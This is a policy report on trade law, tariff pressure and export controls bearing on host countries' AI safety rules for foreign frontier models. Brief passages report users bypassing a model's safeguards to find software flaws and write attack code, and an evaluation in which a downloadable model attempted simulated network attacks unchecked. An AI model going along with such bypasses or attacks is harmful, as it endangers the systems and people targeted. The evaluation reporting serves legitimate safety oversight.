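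Companies can weaken a worldwide safeguard over time. Cookies returned to sites outside the GDPR's reach within five months, and Airbnb narrowed its promise within nine. AI models change faster than websites did. A provider that trains one model to refuse certain requests has to train the next one to do the same, perhaps a few months later, and can reconsider each time. A host country that wants the safeguard to last would have to check every new version.

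The Digital Services Act may soon provide more direct evidence. The Commission has designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as large enough for the Act's extra duties, bringing the number of designated services to 28 (Law360, *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*). OpenAI will have to assess the service's risks and pay for independent audits. Researchers could then compare ChatGPT, which runs on a frontier model, inside and outside the EU, before and after the duties take effect.

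## What trade agreements allow

A provider that objects to a host country's condition can ask its home government to challenge it as a breach of a trade agreement. Nearly all host countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and many have also signed newer agreements with rules for digital companies. Most safety conditions could probably survive a challenge, provided the host applies them evenly and can show they do some good.

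### The WTO's services rules

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995, covers services supplied from abroad, such as a chatbot that runs in California and answers a user in Jakarta. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes that few GATS obligations apply to every service. The main one that does is most-favoured-nation treatment, which forbids a host from treating one member's providers worse than another's. A host that admitted American models and refused equivalent Chinese ones would have to justify the difference.

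Two stronger obligations apply only to the services that a country has listed in its schedule of commitments. Under the market access obligation (Article XVI), the host may not limit how many firms supply the service or how much they supply, or require a particular legal form, such as a subsidiary. Under national treatment (Article XVII), the host must treat foreign providers no less favourably than its own. Whether a rule meets this requirement depends on its effect on competition between foreign and domestic providers, not on whether it is worded the same for both.

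Rules about quality or safety usually count as domestic regulation, which the GATS restricts less. For listed services, the host must administer such rules reasonably, objectively and impartially. Some members have accepted further obligations on licensing and technical standards. These obligations were in force for 58 members by November 2026, according to the WTO's *Services domestic regulation disciplines enter into force for Kazakhstan* (2026). They promote transparency and due process, so they affect how a host runs an approval scheme more than how strict the scheme is.

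A host that breaches an obligation can still rely on the general exceptions in Article XIV, which allow measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health, or to enforce other lawful rules, including those on privacy and safety. The public order exception applies only to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The article's opening words in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* also rule out measures that discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries.

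A separate exception lets a country do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check for itself whether such an emergency existed. A host country worried about a chatbot's advice to teenagers could not use this exception, but a host country in open conflict with the provider's home country might be able to.

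### The gambling case

In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda complained to the WTO about American laws that stopped its gambling websites from taking bets from Americans. The United States had listed "other recreational services" in its schedule of commitments with no limit on supply from abroad, but said it had never meant to include gambling. *United States* (2005), the WTO Appellate Body's report, held that the listing covered gambling anyway.

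The Appellate Body also held that a complete ban amounts to a quota of zero. The American laws therefore breached the market-access commitment, although none of them contained a number. Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of groups critical of the WTO, objects that on this reasoning a ban on dumping toxic waste would also be a breach. Other critics say a ban is not a quota. The boundary between limits on market access and domestic regulation remains unsettled, and Pauwelyn, a trade lawyer, uses the case to try to draw it.

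The United States then relied on the exception for public morals and public order, citing money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary. To decide whether a measure is necessary, it weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. It then considers whether the complaining country has identified a less restrictive alternative that would protect people equally well. The Appellate Body rejected the lower panel's view that the United States should first have negotiated with Antigua, because negotiations might have achieved nothing.

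The United States lost on the requirement to be even-handed. The WTO ruled that it had not shown that its bans applied to foreign and domestic companies alike, because another American law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

The EU's new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent would face the same tests. If an EU commitment covers image generation, the ban counts as a quota of zero and needs an exception. The public morals exception should apply, and the ban covers European developers too. But a member state that blocked foreign "nudifier" sites and left a domestic one running would repeat the US mistake of treating foreign and domestic online betting on horse races differently.

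### Good or service?

WTO members have never settled whether software sent over the internet is a good or a service, and AI models make the question harder. DeepSeek, for example, offered R1 both as a chatbot running on its own servers and as a file of parameters that anyone can download. The chatbot looks like a service, while the file looks more like a program on a disc, which trade law treats as a good.

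Whether a downloaded model counts as a good matters because the WTO's rules on goods apply even if a host country has never promised to open its AI market. If the model is a good, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids mandatory technical requirements that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective. The host would then have to be ready to defend any mandatory technical requirement that restricts trade in models.

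If a model is a service, the commitments that cover it depend on how it is classified. Most countries wrote their schedules of commitments in the 1990s, using headings such as "data processing services" and "database services". A chatbot seems to fit data processing, but one that drafts contracts might count as a legal service. A video generator might count as an audiovisual service, a sector where the EU chose to make no commitments.

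In 2009 China argued that its commitment on distributing sound recordings covered only physical copies, and the Appellate Body held that it covered online distribution too. Given that precedent, a panel would probably read "data processing" broadly enough to include running a language model, but no government has yet asked a panel to decide this.

### Stricter clauses in newer agreements

The American government wrote much stricter digital rules into the Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed in 2016. The United States later withdrew, and the remaining countries kept most of the text in a successor, the CPTPP. Similar rules went into the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) and a 2019 agreement between the United States and Japan. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade*, a study of how these rules spread, describes them as removing what large American technology companies saw as obstacles to their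 business.

The table compares the CPTPP and the USMCA with the EU's 2020 trade agreement with Britain.

| Subject | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–UK agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local presence | No duty to "establish or maintain a representative office" or to be resident | Almost the same words | No duty to establish an enterprise or to be resident |
| Local computers or storage | Ban, with an exception for a "legitimate public policy objective" if the rule is no stricter than required | Ban, with no such exception in the clause | Ban, with a separate provision protecting privacy rules |
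| Source code | No demand for the code of mass-market software as a condition of sale | No demand for source code or "an algorithm expressed in that source code" | No demand for source code |
| Access for regulators | No express exception for investigations | Allowed for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" or similar | Allowed for courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting the public's safety online |

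All three agreements also contain general exceptions based on the GATS. The security exceptions in the CPTPP and the USMCA are broader than the one in the GATS because they let a country act as it considers necessary without fitting its case into a list of circumstances.

The Asia Foundation's *Digital Trade Agreements in Asia and the Pacific* (2024) contrasts the region's binding bans on data localisation with its newer, non-binding provisions on AI governance. A government could therefore breach one of these agreements by requiring local storage of prompts, but not by failing to cooperate on AI safety.

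These clauses protect only providers from countries that have signed the agreement, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the CPTPP. It can help Canada's Cohere in Vietnam, but it does little for OpenAI or Alibaba. China does belong to RCEP, an Asian agreement, but ISEAS, a Singaporean research institute, points out that RCEP has no source-code clause and generally weaker digital rules. The EU, which has the strongest testing duties, has no comparable agreement with the United States or China, so it is among the hosts least constrained in applying those duties to the most important companies.

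The USMCA protects American providers in Canada and Mexico, but at the agreement's six-year review on 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend it in its current form. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that the agreement remains fully in force and that the three countries will now review it every year. They can agree to extend it at any time, and otherwise it expires on 1 July 2036.

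USMCA's digital rules had not changed by 18 October, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), and Mexico expected another round of talks with the United States before the end of the year. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) urges the three governments to renew the agreement and modernise its digital chapter. Canada and Mexico could use the same talks to ask for an explicit right to test AI models.

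### The WTO's e-commerce agreement

A large group of WTO members has negotiated a separate agreement on digital trade, which constrains AI rules much less. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that 66 members, which account for about 70% of world trade, decided in March 2026 to put it into effect among themselves. They include the EU, China, Japan, Korea and Britain. The United States stayed out, according to Kanth's *MC14* (2026), although the first Trump administration had pushed for the negotiations in 2017.

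The agreement text in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) bans customs duties on electronic transmissions and covers matters such as electronic signatures and spam. It does not ban local-presence requirements, data localisation or demands for source code. The United States withdrew its support for binding rules on data flows, localisation and source code in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies. The agreement lets its members return to outstanding issues in later negotiations.

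A host country could even cite one article to defend a rule on chatbots. The article requires governments only to try to ensure that services sold to consumers online are safe "during normal or reasonably foreseeable use".

The agreement takes effect 30 days after 45 members accept it. The EU's acceptance would count as 27, so 18 other members would also need to accept. Switzerland is holding a public consultation on it until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*.

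The e-commerce deal's legal status is also in dispute. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which its participants have not obtained. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that India and Pakistan questioned the participants' use of WTO staff and institutions, and that the United States declared that the deal "is not a WTO agreement". By then the number of participants had risen to 67.

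### American bilateral deals since 2025

The second Trump administration has put digital clauses into a series of bilateral deals. In *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, compares ten that it treats as binding: those with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. Each takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other.

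All ten agreements forbid the partner to discriminate against American digital products, and all but Bangladesh's mention digital services as well. All ten also restrict demands for source code. Eight require the partner to allow business data to move across "trusted borders", a term the quoted clauses do not define. Indonesia agreed not to require companies to process data onshore, particularly in finance, as long as its authorities have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to data held abroad.

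The source-code clauses go further than the USMCA's because they stop the partner from requiring an American company to provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. A model's parameters are not source code, and arguably not an algorithm expressed in it, so the USMCA may not protect them. They are much easier to describe as technology or proprietary knowledge.

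The exception for regulators is narrower than the ban. As in the USMCA, it covers source code and algorithms expressed in that code, for a specific investigation or similar purpose. Read literally, it would let a Cambodian regulator demand a company's code but not its model's parameters, which determine most of what the model can do. The drafters probably did not intend this, but a company could still use the wording to resist a request.

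Several deals also require the partner to admit, without further conformity assessment, American goods that meet American or international standards. If a downloaded model counts as a good, an American company might argue that a model that meets American requirements needs no local test.

Unlike WTO rules, most of the deals let a government that thinks the other has broken the agreement respond under its own law, normally after consultations. Under the Bangladesh deal, for example, the United States may restore its earlier tariffs. A small host country would therefore have little chance to argue its case before a neutral panel. CCIA does not regard the American frameworks with the EU, Korea, India and Britain as binding. Under the Korean framework, Korea's digital laws are not to discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

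### The dispute over source-code clauses

Supporters see these clauses as protection against forced technology transfer, in which a government demands a company's code in the name of security and passes it to a domestic rival. CCIA argues that the clauses keep regulators from using licensing or certification in this way, while the exceptions preserve access for investigations. A safety argument also supports the clauses, because someone could steal a government's copy of a frontier model.

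Critics answer that a government cannot always know in advance what it will need to inspect. Kelsey, in *Opportunities and Challenges for ASEAN and East Asia from the RCEP*, contrasts RCEP's cautious approach, which leaves governments time to develop their own digital strategies, with the binding and enforceable obligations in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. A particular worry is that the word "specific", which clearly covers an inquiry into one company after an accident, may not cover a routine audit of every model before release, when an audit could prevent the most harm.

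For frontier models, both sides probably attach too much importance to source code. Evaluators learn what a model can do mainly by giving it tasks, and reading its training code would seldom reveal whether it can help design a pathogen. It is more useful for them to have a version of the model without its usual filters, a record of its reasoning and enough time for testing. The CPTPP and the USMCA do not clearly restrict requests for any of these. The American bilateral deals might, but most of the countries that signed them with the United States are among those with the least capacity to test models anyway.

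New agreements could resolve much of the conflict by stating that a regulator may test a model's behaviour before release and inspect its parameters on the provider's premises. The regulator would then get its evidence without holding a copy of the parameters.

### Requiring a local representative

The bans on local-presence requirements are the obvious basis for challenging a representative rule, but the strength of the challenge depends largely on what the host country demands. If Vietnam told Cohere to open an office there, Canada would have a strong complaint under the CPTPP. If Cohere only had to appoint a Vietnamese law firm, Canada's complaint would be much weaker, because the company would not have established an office or become resident. The EU's rule lets a provider appoint another firm, and Vietnam's law accepts an authorised representative instead of a commercial presence.

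Korea faces more risk because its trade agreement with the United States also bans local-presence requirements. If the preference for subsidiaries in its pending bill applied only to companies that already have a Korean subsidiary, Korea could argue that it was not requiring any company to establish one.

Under the GATS, a rule that requires only foreign firms to appoint a local representative may look like a breach of national treatment. The host country can answer that officials can already reach domestic firms at their own offices, so the rule makes foreign firms equally reachable. If that argument failed, the country could argue that the rule was necessary to enforce its safety law.

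The host government would then need evidence that it could not reach foreign providers without a representative. It could cite DeepSeek, which told Italy that European law did not apply to it. But Brazil's success against X and the Korean ministry's existing contacts with companies suggest that a host can reach providers without one. A complaining government would propose a less restrictive alternative, such as requiring providers to supply an email address and answer inquiries.

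### Testing a model before release

Suppose a host country requires government evaluators to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations before launch, both with and without its filters. As long as models can pass, the rule is probably domestic regulation and not a quota. But if the host has no domestic model of that size, a foreign provider's government may argue that the rule breaches national treatment because it burdens only foreigners. The host can reply that a domestic model would face the same test, but it would have to show that the threshold corresponds to danger and was not chosen to spare local companies.

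The source-code clauses apply only if evaluators want more than the model's answers, because testing through the interface customers use reveals no code. It is less clear whether the American bilateral deals let evaluators require access to the unfiltered version, since a company could call it proprietary technology. The exception for a specific examination might cover a scheduled test of one named model, but it mentions only code and algorithms.

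The host country could also invoke public order or the protection of life. It would want human uplift tests showing that comparable models add real danger. It should also be able to explain why tests of the filtered version would miss that danger and how it will keep the company's information secret.

The provider's government would probably suggest relying on tests done in the provider's own country. To reject that, the host would need examples of what those tests had missed, or evidence that it could not see enough of the results. A host that demanded months of testing without competent evaluators would have a poor case, because its testing would contribute little to safety.

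### Storing prompts locally

A local storage requirement is the hardest of these conditions to defend. The USMCA forbids countries from requiring companies to use local computers as a condition of doing business, so even a rule that requires only a local copy would probably breach it. The CPTPP has a similarly worded clause but allows rules that serve a legitimate public policy objective and go no further than that objective requires. Under the GATS, the main complaint would be that foreign providers have to build or rent storage that domestic firms already have.

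Privacy is the most promising defence, since the GATS exceptions mention it and chatbot prompts often contain intimate information. The host country would have to show that local storage protects that information better than encryption, limits on access and enforceable contracts would. This is difficult if the provider is American, because American law can require the company to hand over data it holds abroad.

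A defence based on cybersecurity would be weak, because the provider's government could cite the research that found no security benefit from localisation.

If the host says that its regulators need the records, the Indonesian deal offers an obvious alternative, which is to let companies store data anywhere if they guarantee the authorities full access. To rule out that alternative, the host would need to show that companies had promised such access and then failed to provide it. A narrow rule would have the best chance, such as one that requires a local copy of flagged accounts' logs but lets the provider analyse them abroad.

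### Blocking one foreign provider

A country that blocks a single foreign provider may face a complaint of discrimination. Under the GATS, the provider's government could invoke national treatment if a similar domestic service remained available, and most-favoured-nation treatment if a similar service from a third country remained available. Malaysia and Indonesia, which both blocked Grok, are among the countries whose deals with the United States forbid discrimination against American digital services.

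The host government's best answer is that it blocked the company for its conduct and would treat any other company the same way. Reuters' test, which Grok mostly failed and three rival chatbots passed, is an example of the evidence it could use. A government that ran this test on every popular chatbot, including domestic ones, and blocked those that failed would have a strong defence under the public morals exception. Because the three chatbots that passed are also American, it would be hard to argue that the block targeted American companies.

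A block should also end when the problem ends. Malaysia and Indonesia lifted theirs within weeks, which suggests they were not trying to keep out an American competitor. But without a record of testing the new safeguards, they would have had trouble proving how much their blocks contributed to safety.

A host that blocks a provider because of its nationality would need a different defence. The GATS security exception requires circumstances such as an emergency in international relations, and general distrust of a rival would probably not be enough. A host can more easily keep a foreign model off its own ministries' computers, because the main GATS obligations do not apply to services that a government buys for its own use.

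### Few rulings

No WTO panel appears to have ruled on a restriction on an AI model, and no known ruling addresses whether a source-code clause prevents a safety audit. Well-known bans on apps have not led to a ruling either. When India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, China said the ban might break WTO rules but did not bring a case.

Governments have reasons to avoid litigation. The United States has its own restrictions on Chinese technology, so it might not want a strict ruling on security. A case also takes years, and the model in question may be obsolete before it ends. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, so a country that loses can often block the result by appealing. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that 62 WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and Brazil, have agreed to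 use arbitration instead. The United States is not among them, so a dispute between the United States and the EU over the AI Act could end without a binding decision.

Winning a WTO case may not change much. After Antigua won its case against American restrictions on online gambling, arbitrators in 2007 allowed it to suspend, in retaliation, up to $21 million a year in obligations to protect American intellectual property. The United States kept its gambling laws and moved to withdraw the commitment it had broken. An AI provider's home government, if it has enough economic power, has faster options than a WTO case, such as tariffs and its own investigations.

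## Pressure from the provider's home government

A provider's home government can put tariffs on the host country's exports, support the company in the host's courts, or stop the company from supplying its models. The United States has used or attempted all three since 2025, but none of these actions is known to have targeted an AI safety rule.

### Tariffs under Section 301

The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) can investigate a foreign practice at a company's request or on its own initiative, and it can impose tariffs if it finds that the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* explains that a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international obligation. A host country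 could therefore face tariffs over a safety rule that complies with all its trade agreements. The tariffs can also fall on unrelated industries, which gives sugar growers or aircraft makers a reason to lobby their government against the safety rule.

President Trump previously used a faster method, imposing tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act without a trade investigation. In July 2025 he threatened Brazil with a tariff, partly over its courts' orders to American social networks, and three weeks later he ordered an extra 40% under the Act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs based on that law. The administration then turned to Section 301 to rebuild its tariff programme, according to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks 'outcomes' on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU*.

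The ruling changed the procedure for imposing tariffs more than it reduced the threat of them. USTR now has to investigate, invite comments and publish findings about particular practices, so a host can at least see which of its rules are at issue. The process took a year for Brazil but can be much faster. Within five months of the ruling, the White House had announced Section 301 tariffs on more than 60 countries over goods made with forced labour, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports.

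### Brazil, the EU and South Korea

Of the three main disputes over digital rules, only Brazil's has led to a Section 301 tariff. USTR opened the investigation on 15 July 2025, covering digital trade and electronic payments, preferential tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation (USTR, 2026). A 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods took effect on 22 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026) calls it the first major Section 301 tariff on a single country since the Supreme Court's ruling.

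Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026) summarises the findings. The digital findings concern court orders to X, Meta and Google to remove political content, and rules that favour Pix, the central bank's payment system. USTR also cited the 2024 block on X, which had made X comply, as part of the case for a tariff on Brazilian exports. The tariff rests on six subjects, so nobody can say how much the block contributed to it. USTR made no finding on Brazil's limits on sending personal data abroad, and AI safety was not among the six subjects.

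On 25 November 2026, USTR proposed a further duty on Brazilian sugar and a 10% tariff on finished aircraft to "help bring Brazil to the table" (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026). Brazil replied that it would not give in to such threats (Europa Press, *EEUU esboza nuevos aranceles contra Brasil*, 2026). The public can comment on the proposal until 30 December (The Rio Times, *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar*, 2026).

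The EU has faced more threats but no known Section 301 tariff over its digital rules. In December 2025 USTR said it might impose fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to the EU's lawsuits, taxes and fines against American ones. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral among the European companies that USTR said enjoy free access to the American market. Mistral, one of Europe's main AI developers, could therefore lose its American customers because of a dispute over app stores.

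In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). The following month, members of Congress asked him to investigate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump announced an investigation into the EU's fines on American technology companies. It is unclear whether the US Trade Representative has formally opened that investigation.

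The United States is also using other tariffs to press the EU over its digital rules. Penfrat (2026) quotes an October Politico report that the United States would not lower its tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. Those tariffs had reached 50% by 1 December, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026). USTR has also proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods in a separate case about manufacturing, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). That case does not concern digital rules, but it gives American negotiators another concession to offer.

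South Korea's position is less certain. In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that his office had some Section 301 actions "in draft" and wanted "outcomes" from Korea, Australia and the EU. The US complaints about Korea concerned rules that could affect platforms such as Google, X and Meta. It is unclear whether any draft on Korea's digital rules has since become a formal case. Even an unfiled case gives Korean officials a reason to hesitate before adopting a new rule.

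### Could AI safety rules be next?

The complaints in these three disputes concern platforms, payments, fines and taxes, not AI safety. ITIF (2026) gives a broader list of possible targets, with more than 100 foreign policies that it considers digital trade barriers. The kinds it names include competition rules, data localisation, content moderation and sovereign cloud requirements, but not safety testing for AI models.

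This distinction may not last. The Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, so an American case against that law could affect an AI service without any mention of the AI Act. ITIF's main argument against the Digital Markets Act is that the law is discriminatory, partly because five of the seven companies designated under it are American. The same argument could easily be made against a rule limited to the largest AI models, and USTR decides for itself whether to accept the host country's defence.

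The US government can also press companies directly. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned Google, Meta, Apple and others that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their encryption to satisfy foreign governments. An AI company could take this as a reason to apply a safeguard that Europe requires only in Europe. The risk is small for a refusal to help make a nerve agent, which few people would call censorship, but greater for measures against harmful manipulation, which can affect political speech.

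### The American intervention for X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate record of its advertising and barriers to researchers. X and Elon Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to intervene on their side.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) argues that the Commission reached American companies outside its jurisdiction and wrongly looked behind X's corporate structure to hold Musk responsible. It also objects to how the Commission decided which company was the "provider" of the service. An outside government may intervene only if it has an interest in the result, and it can only support one side's case, so it cannot ask the court for a separate remedy.

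This is the first challenge to a penalty under the Digital Services Act to reach the court, and the AI Act raises similar questions because it also puts duties on a "provider" and sets its maximum fines by worldwide turnover. If the court took a narrow view of which companies count, an AI developer might reduce its exposure by selling its models through a small subsidiary. If the Commission wins, it will be better able to prevent this.

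### Withholding the model

A home government can also cut off a model that the host country wants. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. This was reportedly because users could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

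Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, explain that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a provider can easily offer different countries different models. A company can block a country's internet addresses in an afternoon, but it usually has no record of its users' citizenship.

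On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards. Anthropic changed a dangerous frontier model soon after the American order, although it had its own reasons to fix the flaw. No host government is known to have obtained a comparable change.

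The June order showed host countries how quickly they could lose access, though it wasn't retaliation for a foreign rule. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Legal commentators said the order was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. An executive order that month created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release, so more such orders may follow.

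Woodward and Rogoyski compare this power with American control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe, an American ally, paid for its own system, Galileo. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep downloadable models in reserve.

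The reserve has its own safety problem. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If American orders push host countries towards such models, their access will be more secure, but the models they use will have fewer safeguards.

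China may restrict exports of its models too. In October 2026 it proposed controls that would cover foundation models, AI agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The draft lists 23 technologies, AsiaOne reported that month. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface.

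The draft also exempts technology that is already public, so a ministry in Jakarta could keep using a Chinese model it had downloaded. It might need Beijing's approval to get the next one, although open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. If the final rules discouraged Chinese companies from publishing their most dangerous models, people in every country would be safer from misuse, but host countries would have less to fall back on if the United States cut them off.

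### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht argues that, because of this imbalance, middle powers cannot use domestic rules to constrain frontier developers. His conclusion depends on four premises.

Leicht argues that the host needs the best models for security, because a country with weaker AI than its adversaries is easier to attack. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, but they note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software. A host that fixed those failings could probably manage for a few months without the newest model.

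A developer can do without most individual host countries, because each accounts for only a small share of its revenue. The EU is the main exception.

Brazil's experience with social networks supports the expectation that the home government will side with the developer. Its support is less certain on AI safety, because the June order showed that Washington fears some of the same abilities that a host country would want to test for. An administration that fights a fine on Google might well tolerate a foreign test of AI models for cyberattack skills.

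**The host has no good substitute.** Few countries can afford to train a frontier model. Downloadable models weaken this premise, but the Kimi K3 results suggest that in July such models were still well behind in cybersecurity.

If all four premises hold, a developer can refuse any condition that it would find very burdensome. But the premises do not imply that it would refuse a condition that is easy to meet, such as training a model to turn down requests for help with a pathogen. Leicht's argument applies much more strongly to burdensome conditions that the home government also opposes.

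### How hosts could gain leverage

Several host countries could act together. Suppose ten countries each provide 2% of a developer's profit, and complying with a safety condition would cost it 5% of that profit. The developer would rather leave any one country than comply, but it would comply to keep all ten. Acting together would protect the hosts less against the home government, which has shown it can put tariffs on more than 60 countries at once. Members of the coalition would also be tempted to settle separately, as the Philippines did with X over Grok.

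A government can instead set conditions as a customer, as Japan does by requiring tests of the generative AI it buys. The tests can help everyone if a ministry buys the same model the public uses, but most governments buy too little to change how a company trains a model. Purchasing conditions can also draw American complaints, since governments often impose the sovereign cloud requirements on ITIF's list through their own contracts.

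Some middle powers also control inputs that AI developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make most of the fast memory used with them. But withholding these inputs would hurt the whole industry, including the host country's own largest exporters, and would take a long time to affect models whose developers already have the chips they need. Threatening to do so would be out of proportion to a demand for a test report. These inputs are more useful for protecting a country's own access to models. A country that supplies memory chips, for example, can reasonably ask Washington to promise not to cut off its access to American models.

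American politics could help hosts more than any of these. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the publication Transformer judged that month that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. One proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If it became law, USTR would find it harder to call a similar foreign requirement unreasonable, because American developers would already face one at home. But USTR answers to the president, so the new majority cannot easily stop him from using Section 301. Some members of Congress have also been urging him to use it against the EU.

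### Has any host softened an AI safety rule?

There is no documented case of a host country softening an AI safety condition because of American pressure. The documented concessions concern taxes, and the link to AI rules is an inference.

| What the host did | Evidence that American pressure caused it | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 | Strong: Trump had broken off trade talks over the tax two days earlier | Tax |
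| France held off raising its digital services tax to 6% | Moderate: Greer credited American pressure | Tax |
| The EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems in its July 2026 amendments | Weak: the timing fits | Partly safety |
| South Korea deferred most fines under its AI Basic Act | Weak: the timing fits | Partly safety |

The EU had other reasons for the postponement. Companies including Airbus and Mistral had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The amendments also tightened the Act by adding the ban on "nudifier" systems. The rules on general-purpose models, which matter most for dangerous capabilities, became enforceable on schedule. The AI Office sent its first formal questions a month after Trump announced his investigation.

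Korea's deferral also covers Korean companies, and its pending bill would tighten the rule on local representatives. That bill would be hard to explain if the government intended to appease Washington, although the government may still drop it.

Pressure can also work without leaving much evidence. A ministry that decides not to propose a testing rule, or a regulator that asks for a smaller change than it wanted, seldom says that it feared tariffs. The closest thing to a documented concession on AI is the protection for source code and proprietary technology in the bilateral deals that countries such as Malaysia and Cambodia signed with the United States. These countries had no binding rule requiring developers to test their models, so the deals did not weaken an existing one, but they may have made it harder to introduce one.

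## Whether divergent rules reduce safety

A host country that keeps its AI rules despite American pressure still faces the objection that many different national rules make models less safe. The argument has four premises:

1. National rules differ.
2. Meeting them separately takes staff and time.
3. Developers would otherwise use that staff and time to make their models safer.
4. The extra rules add less safety than this diversion costs.

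There is good evidence that national AI rules diverge. Fritz and Giardini coded 70 requirements in 11 comprehensive AI rulebooks, paragraph by paragraph. Governments that shared broad principles gave them different weight, chose different ways to apply them, and differed on the details even when they chose the same way. Fairness, for example, accounted for more than 30% of China's requirements but only 15% of the EU's. However, several of the rulebooks were still proposals, and most countries' provisions on frontier models are not binding. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that only the EU and California required companies to report AI incidents in May 2026. Frontier developers therefore have few binding safety regimes to reconcile so far.

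### Additional, duplicate and conflicting rules

The other premises depend on how the rules differ. An additional rule requires safety work that no other rule does. For example, the EU's Code of Practice makes signatories examine the risk of manipulation. This work costs money, but it would also cost money if a single regulator required it, so the complaint is about strictness rather than divergence.

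The fragmentation argument is strongest against duplicate rules, which make a company repeat work it has already done. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a "critical safety incident" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026), but it gives developers 72 hours to report one instead of California's 15 days. From January 2027, a company will have to send both states the same facts on different timetables.

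A company can often avoid some of the duplication. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for the safety framework that both the Code and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) require. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. The November version covers both and marks the source of each passage. It added few sections, one of which covers risks from models that a company uses internally. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either set of rules, and Anthropic still chose to publish a separate framework for California.

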